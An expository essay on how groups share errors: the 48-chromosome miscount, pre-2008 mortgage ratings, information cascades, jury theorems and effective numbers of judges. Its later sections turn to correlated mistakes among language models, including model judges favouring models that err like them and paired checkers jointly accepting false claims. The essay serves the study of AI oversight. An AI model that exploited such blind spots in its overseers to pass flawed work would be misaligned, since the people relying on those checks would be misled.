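# Dissent, rival hypotheses and red teams as protection against shared error in science, markets and AI systems

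## How groups come to agree on a wrong answer

A collective error is a wrong answer that most of a group has accepted. Even able and honest people make such errors, because their mistakes are often linked. They may have learned from the same source, used the same instrument or taken one another's word. Over time, science and markets have developed safeguards against such errors, including independent judgment, rival hypotheses, appointed critics, peer review, replication and bets against the prevailing price. AI systems now do some of the work in science and markets that these safeguards protect, and they can share mistakes too.

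### The human chromosome count

A human cell normally holds 46 chromosomes, the threadlike bodies that carry the genes, but from the 1920s until 1956 biologists taught that it holds 48.

The earliest counts of human chromosomes came out near 24. Kevles (1985), in *Human Chromosomes*, attributes this to the use of corpses, in which chromosomes quickly clump together. In 1912 the Belgian cytologist Hans von Winiwarter used fresh surgical tissue and counted 47 for men and 48 for women. Theophilus Painter of the University of Texas then studied the testes of three castrated asylum patients, found the male Y chromosome that von Winiwarter had missed, and settled on 48 for both sexes. Painter noted in 1923 that the best cells showed only 46, according to Ferguson-Smith (2015) in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*. At least 40 studies over the next 33 years nevertheless confirmed 48.

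Much of the error came from the method. Chromosomes become separately visible only while a cell divides, and cytologists of the time cut tissue into such thin slices that one nucleus might span two or three of them and a single chromosome might appear twice. Chromosomes also overlapped within a slice, and an observer's expectations could influence whether they counted an L-shape as one bent chromosome or two straight ones.

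In 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu, in Galveston, found that a dilute rinse swells the cell and spreads the chromosomes apart. Hsu now had far better images than Painter but still published a count of 48 chromosomes. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* reports that Hsu scored 91 of 124 spleen cells at 48 and only 11 at 46, the correct number. Kevles reports that Hsu later recalled of many of those cells, "I had difficulty in getting the count to equal 48."

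Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Lund, Sweden, corrected the count while studying the shape of chromosomes, though they had not set out to dispute the number. They combined Hsu's rinse with a drug that halts cells in mid-division, and they squashed the cells flat instead of slicing them. Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, reported 46 chromosomes in all but 4 of 265 cells from four embryos. They also reported that another team had repeatedly counted 46 in embryonic liver cells the previous spring, but had suspended its study because it could not find all 48.

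Martin (2004), in *Can't any body count?*, doubts that "error" is the right word for the count of 48, since several independent investigators backed Painter and what passes for one chromosome depends on the technique. That is fair to Painter, but harder to reconcile with Tjio and Levan's view that many photographs already in print fitted 46 better than 48. Distillations' *Joe Hin Tjio Counts Chromosomes* (2024) attributes the long delay to the authority of Painter's study. That seems too simple, because for thirty years hardly anyone had slides good enough to overrule him. The wrong count arose from poor images and persisted for a while after they improved because researchers expected to find 48.

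The mistaken belief that humans have 48 chromosomes misled research on Down's syndrome. In 1952 Ursula Mittwoch examined the sex cells of a man with the syndrome and counted 24 chromosomes, exactly half of 48, which implied that a chromosomal fault was not the cause. The cause is an extra chromosome, which a Paris group found in 1958, two years after the accepted count changed to 46.

### Mortgage ratings before 2008

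Something similar happened in American finance, where banks pooled home loans and sold claims on each pool in layers, or tranches, with the safest layer first in line for payment. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, graded the tranches, with AAA as the top grade. Most tranches carried grades from at least two agencies, which looked like a second opinion. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that the agencies' grades correlated at 0.96 to 0.98. Three accurate raters would also agree closely, so the correlation alone does not show a shared error. But the rating models all failed to allow properly for house prices moving together across the whole country. Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been AAA. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, wrote that major firms and investors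 had "blindly relied" on the agencies.

The credit rating failure was narrower than its reputation suggests. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed mortgage securities through 2013 and found that three-quarters of the AAA ones had practically no losses. The inflated ratings were mostly A or below (*Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, US National Bureau of Economic Research digest, 2018). Some of the worst downgrades that Benmelech and Dlugosz record were of securities made from other mortgage securities, where a wrong assumption about correlation counts more than once.

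### Shared methods, copying and pressure

Members of a group can come to share an error because they use the same evidence or methods, copy one another, or face pressure to conform. These causes often occur together but call for different remedies.

People who share evidence or a method can make the same mistake even when they work in complete isolation. Two cytologists on different continents who sliced testes would have met the same tangle of chromosomes. A third using the same method would help little, because the value of adding judges depends on their error correlation, the degree to which they tend to be wrong on the same questions. The remedy is a different method, as it was in Lund.

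People can copy each other into the same wrong answer even if they don't share an instrument. Someone who sees what others have concluded treats it as evidence, usually with good reason, and gives less weight to what they saw themselves. Hsu's counts seem to partly reflect this kind of copying. Recording their own judgment before seeing anyone else's protects people against it.

Under pressure to conform, a person privately thinks the group is wrong but goes along to avoid consequences such as ridicule or losing a job. Psychologists have studied this in the laboratory since Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Copying changes what people believe, while pressure may change only what they say, so a secret ballot can undo the effects of pressure but not those of copying. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which is happening. Tjio and Levan declined to announce 46 as the human chromosome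 number until someone had checked the cells that produce sperm. Kevles detects some anxiety about challenging Painter in that decision, though it may also have been ordinary scientific caution.

### The information cascade

Copying can mislead a group even when every member reasons perfectly, as the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In a simple version of their model, people take turns choosing between options A and B, which are equally likely at the start to be the right one. Each person receives a private clue that points to the right option two times in three, and sees what earlier people chose but not their clues.

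The first person follows their own clue. The second person makes the same choice if their clue agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it disagrees, because the two clues then cancel out.

Suppose both chose A, and the third person's clue points to B. The first choice is as strong as one clue for A, which gives odds of 2 to 1. The second choice is weaker evidence, because that person may have flipped a coin. Someone in that position picks A five times in six if A is right and four times in six if A is wrong, which gives odds of 5 to 4 for A. The third person's own clue gives odds of 2 to 1 for B. Multiplying these odds gives 5 to 4 for A, so the third person chooses A against their own clue. The fourth person can work this out, so they learn nothing from the third choice and face the same calculation, as does everyone after them. This is called an information cascade, in which each person acts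 reasonably by copying those before them and ignoring their own evidence.

The chance of a wrong cascade follows from the first two choices:

- Both are right with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, and a correct cascade begins.
- Both are wrong with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and a wrong cascade begins.
- They differ with probability 2/9. The two clues then cancel, and the third person starts afresh.

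Since a split only restarts the process, a cascade forms sooner or later. It is wrong with probability (2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29 percent, compared with 33 percent for a person acting alone. A line of a thousand people therefore does barely better than its first member. If just 101 of them had voted on their own clues without seeing one another's choices, the majority would have been wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time.

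The same arithmetic makes a cascade easy to break. Public opinion rests on the first two matching choices, so it stays at 5 to 2 against B however long the line grows. If one person shows everyone a clue for B, instead of only announcing a choice, the odds fall to 5 to 4, and the next person who holds a clue for B will follow it.

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model on students. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and a second urn held the reverse. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and six students in turn drew a ball in private, put it back and announced which urn they thought it came from. Correct guesses earned cash. In the sessions with this design, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. Some students, though, guessed according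 to their own ball even when the odds favoured the other urn.

Urn experiments leave out much of what people can do outside the laboratory, such as give reasons, wait, or look again. The model also assumes that errors in people's private clues are independent, so it overestimates how much a secret ballot would help in a case like the chromosome count, where most of the clues came from the same kind of slide.

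### Diversity and contestation

Epistemic diversity and contestation both protect a group against shared error, but writers on the subject often treat them as the same thing. Epistemic diversity means differences among a group's members in evidence, methods, assumptions or hypotheses that can affect what they conclude. Contestation is any practice in which someone challenges a claim and has both the means and a reason to show it false.

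Some members of a group can have evidence against the accepted answer and still not challenge it. By the spring of 1955, one team had slides showing 46 human chromosomes, while textbooks gave 48, but it set the study aside. The evidence became public only because Tjio and Levan heard of it and mentioned it. Dissent can also fail when the dissenter uses the same methods as everyone else. A skeptic who set out to refute Painter's count of 48 in 1930 would have sliced the same tissue in the same way, and would probably have counted 48 too.

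John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defense of open disagreement. Mill argued that whoever silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. The silenced opinion may be true or, more often, hold part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it will forget the grounds for their own belief and hold it as a prejudice. Mill added that a person should hear the opposing case from those who believe it. He was arguing against suppression, however. Nobody suppressed the correct count of 46 human chromosomes, and freedom to object does little in a group where no one thinks of objecting.

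Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that no number of agreeing observations can prove a general claim, but a single sound observation can refute it. Scientists should therefore actively try to refute their theories, and forty confirmations of 48 are worth little if none of them was a serious attempt to find another number. Popper did not expect individual scientists to be impartial, and he argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that objectivity comes from their public criticism of one another.

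The usual objection to Popper's rule is that a contrary observation can always be blamed on something else, and cytologists had plausible grounds for doing so. The physician Paul Polani and a colleague once counted 45 chromosomes in a cell and mistrusted the result, partly because it did not fit the accepted count of 48. Tjio and Levan also threw out many low counts, but they did so rightly, because the cells looked damaged. The rule leaves open who decides which observations are sound.

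Helen Longino's answer in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) is that the community decides, and that it decides well only under certain conditions. An assumption that everyone shares is invisible to all of them, so someone has to bring a different one. Longino then sets four requirements for criticism to be effective:

- There are recognized public places for it, such as journals and conferences.
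- The community responds to it, so that beliefs change over time.
- Critics and defenders share some standards to which both can appeal.
- Qualified people have equal intellectual authority, so that rank or power does not settle the matter.

The mortgage ratings show why the requirement of a response matters. Two industry experts, Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai, warned in print in 2003 that the rating models left out the way a common economic shock pushes many borrowers into default together. Moody's introduced new methods over the next two years, partly to deal with pools concentrated in housing. The securities it rated with those methods performed badly, and a later critic suspected that the new assumptions were laxer than the old. There was a venue for criticism and even a reply, but the error remained. Longino's conditions are also hard to apply in some cases, because a community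 that must answer every critic can be kept busy by people with no interest in the truth.

### Language models, preference training and agents

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. In a later stage, called preference training, they adjust it again to give answers that people prefer, or that get high scores from a reward model, a second program built to predict people's ratings. An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps. It can search the web, run code or send messages, and use the result to decide what to do next. Several agents can work on one task and read one another's answers.

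Each of these ways of linking errors has a counterpart in AI systems. Models trained on much the same text share evidence. Agents that see earlier answers can copy them. Preference training can reward a model for agreeing with its user against the evidence. This tendency, called sycophancy, resembles conformity in its effects, though the process inside the model may be different.

Developers can also lose disagreement before a model exists. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe how this happens when people label training examples, such as by marking hateful comments. The labelers often disagree, sometimes because a few of them know more about the matter, and a majority vote then discards the minority's answer without anyone having to rebut it. Fazelpour and Fleisher distinguish this from monoculture, in which many decision-makers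 rely on the same method, model or source and so tend to fail together. Several moderation systems could each ignore their dissenting labelers and still make different mistakes, provided each drew its labelers from a different population. If the populations were alike, the systems would tend to miss the same things.

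## Why a group corrects errors only when its members err differently

Voting and averaging improve on individual judgment because one person's mistake can cancel another's, but they cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes. A few lines of algebra show how much a group gains from extra members and how quickly that gain runs out when their errors are correlated.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed that a majority can be more reliable than its members if they err independently. In his model, voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, regardless of whether the others are right. Under these conditions, by Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority becomes more reliable as voters join (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its probability of being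 right approaches 1.

If 11 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 98 percent. The 75 percent is the sum of the chances that exactly 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11 of the 11 voters are right, which are 22.07, 23.65, 17.74, 8.87, 2.66 and 0.36 percent. The chance that exactly k are right is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 11, times 0.6 to the power k, times 0.4 to the power 11 − k.

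Shared evidence or methods can make voters' errors dependent even in a secret ballot, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a noisy or overheated room can do the same. Suppose the evidence is sound in three cases out of four, and each voter is then right 70 percent of the time. In the fourth case it is misleading, and each is right only 30 percent of the time. Each voter is right 60 percent of the time overall, but a majority of 11 such voters is right only 71 percent of the time. No group of them, however large, can exceed 75 percent, because a large group gets almost every misleading case wrong. Even a million of these voters are only about as reliable as Condorcet's eleven. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this result in 2013.

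The theorem also assumes that all voters are equally able. If two voters who are right 60 percent of the time join one who is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time, even if their errors are independent, because the two weaker voters can outvote the expert.

### Crowd error and diversity

For numerical estimates there is an exact relation between the error of a group's average and the spread of its members' guesses:

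crowd error = average individual error − diversity

Crowd error equals average individual error minus diversity, an identity that the political scientist Scott Page named the diversity prediction theorem. Crowd error is the squared distance between the average guess and the truth. Average individual error is the mean squared distance of the guesses from the truth, and diversity is their mean squared distance from the average guess.

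Suppose three people guess that a 100-meter bridge is 80, 110 and 125 meters long. Their average is 105, so the crowd error is 5² = 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, with a mean of 375. The squared distances from 105 are 625, 25 and 400, with a mean of 350. The identity gives the same crowd error, 375 − 350 = 25.

If the first person guesses 120 instead of 80, that guess is just as far from the truth, so the average individual error is still 375. But all three guesses are now too high, so diversity falls to 39 and the crowd error rises to 336. The average guess is now off by 18 meters instead of 5.

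The relation always holds, because each person's error is the difference between their guess and the average guess, plus the difference between the average guess and the truth. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish, since differences from an average add up to zero. Diversity can't be negative, so the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the members' average squared error. The average guess can still be worse than the best member's guess.

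Under the identity, a change that increases diversity makes the crowd less accurate if it increases the average individual error more, so the identity is not a reason to make a group as diverse as possible. If the first person guesses 20, diversity rises from 350 to 2,150, but the average individual error rises from 375 to 2,375, so the crowd error grows from 25 to 225. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) likewise stresses that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the identity. A new member helps if their errors offset those of the others, which is unlikely if they guess wildly.

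### How many judges a correlated group is worth

The identity describes one set of guesses after the fact. Predicting how much another judge would help requires knowing ρ, the correlation between the judges' errors.

Let N judges answer many questions. Each judge's errors average out to zero over the questions, and their mean square, the variance, is σ². For any two judges, the average product of their errors is ρσ². The error of the group's average is the sum of the N individual errors divided by N. Squaring that sum produces N squares, each worth σ² on average, and N(N − 1) products of two different judges' errors, each worth ρσ². Dividing by N² gives:

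variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

As the number of judges grows, the term containing N shrinks, but the judges' shared error, ρσ², stays the same.

Fully independent judges would have a variance of σ²/N. Setting σ²/N_eff equal to the expression above gives the effective number of judges, the number of independent ones who would do as well:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

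With 100 judges and ρ = 0.2, N_eff is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. As N grows, N_eff rises toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

| Error correlation ρ | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

So lowering the correlation between judges' errors usually helps more than adding judges. Ten judges with ρ = 0.1 are equivalent to 5.3 independent judges, more than any number of judges with ρ = 0.2 can reach. If the errors of the three mortgage-rating agencies had been as closely correlated as their grades, which they probably were not, their three opinions would have been equivalent to 1.02 independent ones. The same formula applies to language models, whose error correlations researchers have begun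 to measure.

The formula assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated, and it leaves out any bias that persists across all questions, which averaging never removes. It is also exact only for averages. For example, the voters who faced misleading evidence one time in four have ρ = 0.125, which caps N_eff at 8, but a very large group of them did about as well in a majority vote as 11 independent voters.

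### Do diverse groups beat groups of the ablest?

The groups discussed so far only pool their members' answers. The economist Lu Hong and Scott Page studied groups that search for a solution together. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they concluded from a computer simulation and a theorem that "diversity trumps ability".

In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a short program with three different step sizes, each between 1 and 12. It checks the points that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its three steps leads to one. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends only when none of them can find a higher value from the same point.

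Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible solvers and compared the ten best with ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the random groups averaged 94.53 and the best groups 92.56. The top solvers had similar step sizes and tended to get stuck in the same places. When steps could be as long as 20, the gap widened, with the random groups averaging 96.08 and the best groups 93.52. With steps up to 12 and groups of 20, the gap narrowed to about one point because the larger group of top solvers was more varied.

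However, the best solvers had only a small advantage in ability for diversity to overcome. In the one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 working alone and the worst scored 84.3.

The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver can find the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can improve on it.
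- One solver is better than all the rest.

Hong and Page then draw a very large number of solvers at random, with repeats allowed. They prove that, for suitable group sizes, a random group outperforms a group of the same size made up of the best solvers.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem is almost true by assumption. She illustrates the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. A random group of fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, and by the theorem's third assumption all six together always find the best solution. A pool of ten thousand throws will almost certainly include at least fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of one program, which sometimes gets stuck. The theorem therefore compares all six solvers with one solver working alone. A manager can't hire fifty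 copies of the same job applicant, but an operator of AI agents can come close to doing so, though copies of a language model usually vary somewhat in their answers.

Thompson also found an error in the theorem. If two solutions can have equal value, a solver may move between them without improving anything, and the whole group can stay stuck. Ruling out ties fixes the error. Thompson then reran the simulation with groups chosen for the greatest possible diversity on Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the median random group. Thompson concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness.

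That last conclusion has not held up well. Duijf, reviewing the debate later in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, considers that Daniel Kuehn and Daniel Singer have answered it adequately. Singer proposed a better measure of diversity, the share of all available step sizes that the group's members cover between them. Holman, Grim and colleagues raised a more damaging criticism by showing that the "best" solvers in the model do not repeat their success on new problems, so that success is closer to luck than to expertise. The replication *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

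### When expertise outweighs diversity

Duijf built a different model for questions with two possible answers, in which expertise means access to better sources. Each source gives the right answer with some fixed probability, and each person adopts the answer that most of their own sources give.

Two of Duijf's examples show that whether experts outperform a diverse team can depend on how much better the experts' sources are. Both examples have 18 sources and teams of three people who each consult three of them. In the first, four sources are right 60 percent of the time and the rest 59 percent. The experts each choose from the top four, so their sources overlap heavily. When they vote, the team is right 64.8 percent of the time, the same as each expert alone. A team whose members have no source in common is right about 70 percent of the time. In the second example, the top four sources are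 right 90 percent of the time and the rest 50 percent. The experts are right 97 percent of the time, while a diverse team that happens to use only the poor sources is right half the time.

Duijf then simulated teams of nine people, each with five of 13 or 17 sources. Diverse teams did better when the sources averaged 70 or 75 percent accuracy, and expert teams did better when the average was 55 or 60 percent and some sources were close to useless or worse. At 65 percent the result was close. It made little difference whether members shared only their opinions or all their evidence. When they shared only opinions, the expert team was never more than 1.7 percentage points better than its best member, so most of the other eight experts' effort was redundant.

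Duijf selects the experts in this model by their true accuracy, which gives expertise an advantage it often lacks in real institutions. A committee that picks members by reputation may get the overlap without the accuracy. The kind of task also matters. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more in numerical estimation and ability mattered more in hard technical problems.

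Hong and Page's claim holds only in a narrower form than their slogan. A group that searches together gets stuck only where every member would get stuck alone, and people selected by the same test tend to be alike, so they tend to get stuck in the same places. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups are likely to be more varied than expert ones when a problem has many dead ends and there are many ways to search. This is a good reason to consider more than test scores when choosing a team, but not to ignore them.

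### What happens when people see one another's estimates

If diversity reduces crowd error, letting people see one another's answers should be risky. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this on 144 students in Zurich, in 12 groups of 12. The students gave five successive estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' answers on two questions, the group's average on two, and everyone's estimates on the other two. They were paid for accuracy but not for agreement.

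The students' guesses were too skewed for a plain average to be useful. On the murder question, a few very high guesses raised the average first guess to 838, when the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore worked with logarithms, which amounts to using the geometric mean, in this case 174.

Seeing others' estimates made the students' guesses much less diverse but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The truth ended up closer to the edge of the range of guesses, so an outsider who consulted the group would have been more easily misled. The students also became more confident.

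These results are less negative than the paper's title suggests. By the diversity identity, if diversity falls and crowd error stays the same, average individual error must fall. A reanalysis of the data the same year confirmed that the individual students had become more accurate. The crowd's average was no worse, though it gave a false impression of certainty. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the crowd's lack of improvement surprising, because feedback had made estimates more accurate in earlier research.

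In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, in which everyone had the same number of contacts; a centralized network, in which a few people had far more influence than the rest; or a control group with no contact. In the decentralized networks, the group's estimates became more accurate even as opinions converged. In the centralized networks, the outcome depended on the central people, and the group's estimates were as likely to become less accurate as more accurate.

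In a doctoral dissertation that includes the experiment, Becker (2018) explains the improvement with a model in which each person's new estimate in a round is a weighted average of their own last estimate and their contacts' average. If everyone gives their own view the same weight, a decentralized group converges on its original average. But the people who were more accurate at the start revised their answers less, so the others moved toward them. Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such an improvement.

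Such a pull does not always help, as the bridge example shows. Suppose the person who guessed 110 refuses to move and the other two eventually adopt that guess. In the group that guessed 120, 110 and 125, the crowd error falls from 336 to 100. In the group that guessed 80, 110 and 125, it rises from 25 to 100, because the errors in that group were already canceling out.

This may be why experiments on social influence disagree. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the network's effect depends on how the first, private estimates are distributed.

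The group's gain may also be fragile. When Becker repeated the experiment with financial forecasts, individuals still became more accurate, but the group average did not detectably improve. Discussion can have a further advantage over averaging if it reveals who is good at the task. In the simulations in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, discussion worked better in the long run when members' skills were mixed, because they learned whom to follow, while averaging private estimates worked better when members were about equally skilled.

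## The errors that AI models share

Language models tend to get the same questions wrong, which limits the benefit of asking several of them. Researchers have measured this on a large scale since 2025, mostly by giving many models the same test and comparing their mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, since two good models often agree because both are right. On the leaderboard with 71 models, every question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time, but they agreed 60 percent of the time. On the leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options,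 the models agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

Some of this agreement is to be expected, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often two models agree than would be expected from their accuracy alone. The simplest version of this score is (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement). Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time are both right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they match on 82 percent. If they match on 91 percent instead, the score is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by counting different wrong answers as disagreement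 and by using the probability that each model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups.

Shared mistakes also distort grading, because a model grading another's work will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51 percent to 41 percent.

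### Panels of models

Developers often have several models vote on whether an AI system's output is good, expecting the panel to be more reliable than a single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judge models from seven developers. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer among 100 people counted as correct.

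The nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges (its N_eff). Adding more similar judges could not raise this number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates was right about 94 percent of the time. On two further sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered N_eff slightly, to 1.94.

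Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of the items. But N_eff was only 2.67 even on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of people have an N_eff of 4.0 to 5.8 on the same three sets. That comparison favors people, because their majority defines the right answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, below the 90.5 percent of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

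Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but unequal ability also played a part. The models' scores ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 percent, with a mean of about 75, and the vote beat 11 of the 15. Still, a vote among 15 independent models with those scores would have been right about 98 percent of the time, so the shared errors lowered its accuracy considerably. Manrique and colleagues also found that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and they conclude that the group has the answer but that voting fails to recover it. The figure is weak evidence for this, because with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

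Shared error appears to be even stronger in numerical estimation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough estimates of quantities by 15 small models. Each model's answers scattered almost independently around its own average, so repeated sampling could remove the scatter. But the averages tended to be wrong in the same direction, with errors that correlated at 0.83, or at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. At a correlation of 0.65, the 15 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

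### Questions that every model gets wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that the average correlation between pairs of models does not show how often all the models in a group fail at once. A vote can only return an answer that some model gave, and the same is true of a router, a program that sends each question to one of the models. If all the models are wrong on the same fraction β of the questions, neither method can be right on more than 1 − β of them.

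Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on half of them. In one case, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and a different model is wrong alone on each of the other three quarters. The majority is then right 75 percent of the time, which is the best that any method of choosing among the models' answers could do. In another case, all three are right on one quarter, and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. At least one model is always right, so a perfect method of choosing would be right 100 percent of the time, but the majority is right only 25 percent of the time. In both cases, the correlation between any two models' errors is zero.

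Chen compared 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

Sometimes every model fails because the question is bad. All 15 models missed five of the Colombian law questions, one of which was about a document they had not received. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions in a large benchmark that all 37 of its models missed, and traces some of the agreement on wrong answers to flaws in the test. But flawed tests don't explain most shared error. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5 percent of the answer key as possibly wrong, and dropping those items changed the models' common error by only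 about 5 percent.

### When two checkers accept the same false claim

In many systems one model checks another's work, and a disagreement between them triggers a closer look. Such a system misses what Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call false agreement, in which two checkers both accept the same false claim. If the checkers wrongly accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors correlate at ρ, then:

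false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent checkers would have by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap due to correlation.

If two checkers have error rates of 10 and 5 percent and their errors are independent, they both accept 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent of false claims. The standard deviations of their errors are 0.300 and 0.218, so each 0.1 of correlation adds about 0.1 × 0.300 × 0.218, or 0.65 percentage points. The share that both accept can't exceed 5 percent, the error rate of the better checker. It reaches that limit at a correlation of about 0.69, where the weaker checker catches none of the better one's mistakes. Two pairs of checkers with these same error rates can therefore differ tenfold in how many false claims they let through.

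Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on five sets of claims. They took each model's verdicts from its text and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

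About half of the false agreement came from the product p₁p₂, which a lower correlation does not change. A partner from another family can also be less accurate. Two of the five families had only one model each, and both models were rather inaccurate and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without those two models, the second probe's false agreement was 8.4 percent both within and across families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether its members shared a developer.

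This finding may not carry over to more accurate checkers. As errors become rarer, p₁p₂ shrinks faster than the term that depends on correlation. For the checkers with error rates of 10 and 5 percent, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower false agreement from 2.9 to 2.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving the first checker's error rate to 5 percent would lower false agreement to 2.0 percent.

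### Choosing models for diversity

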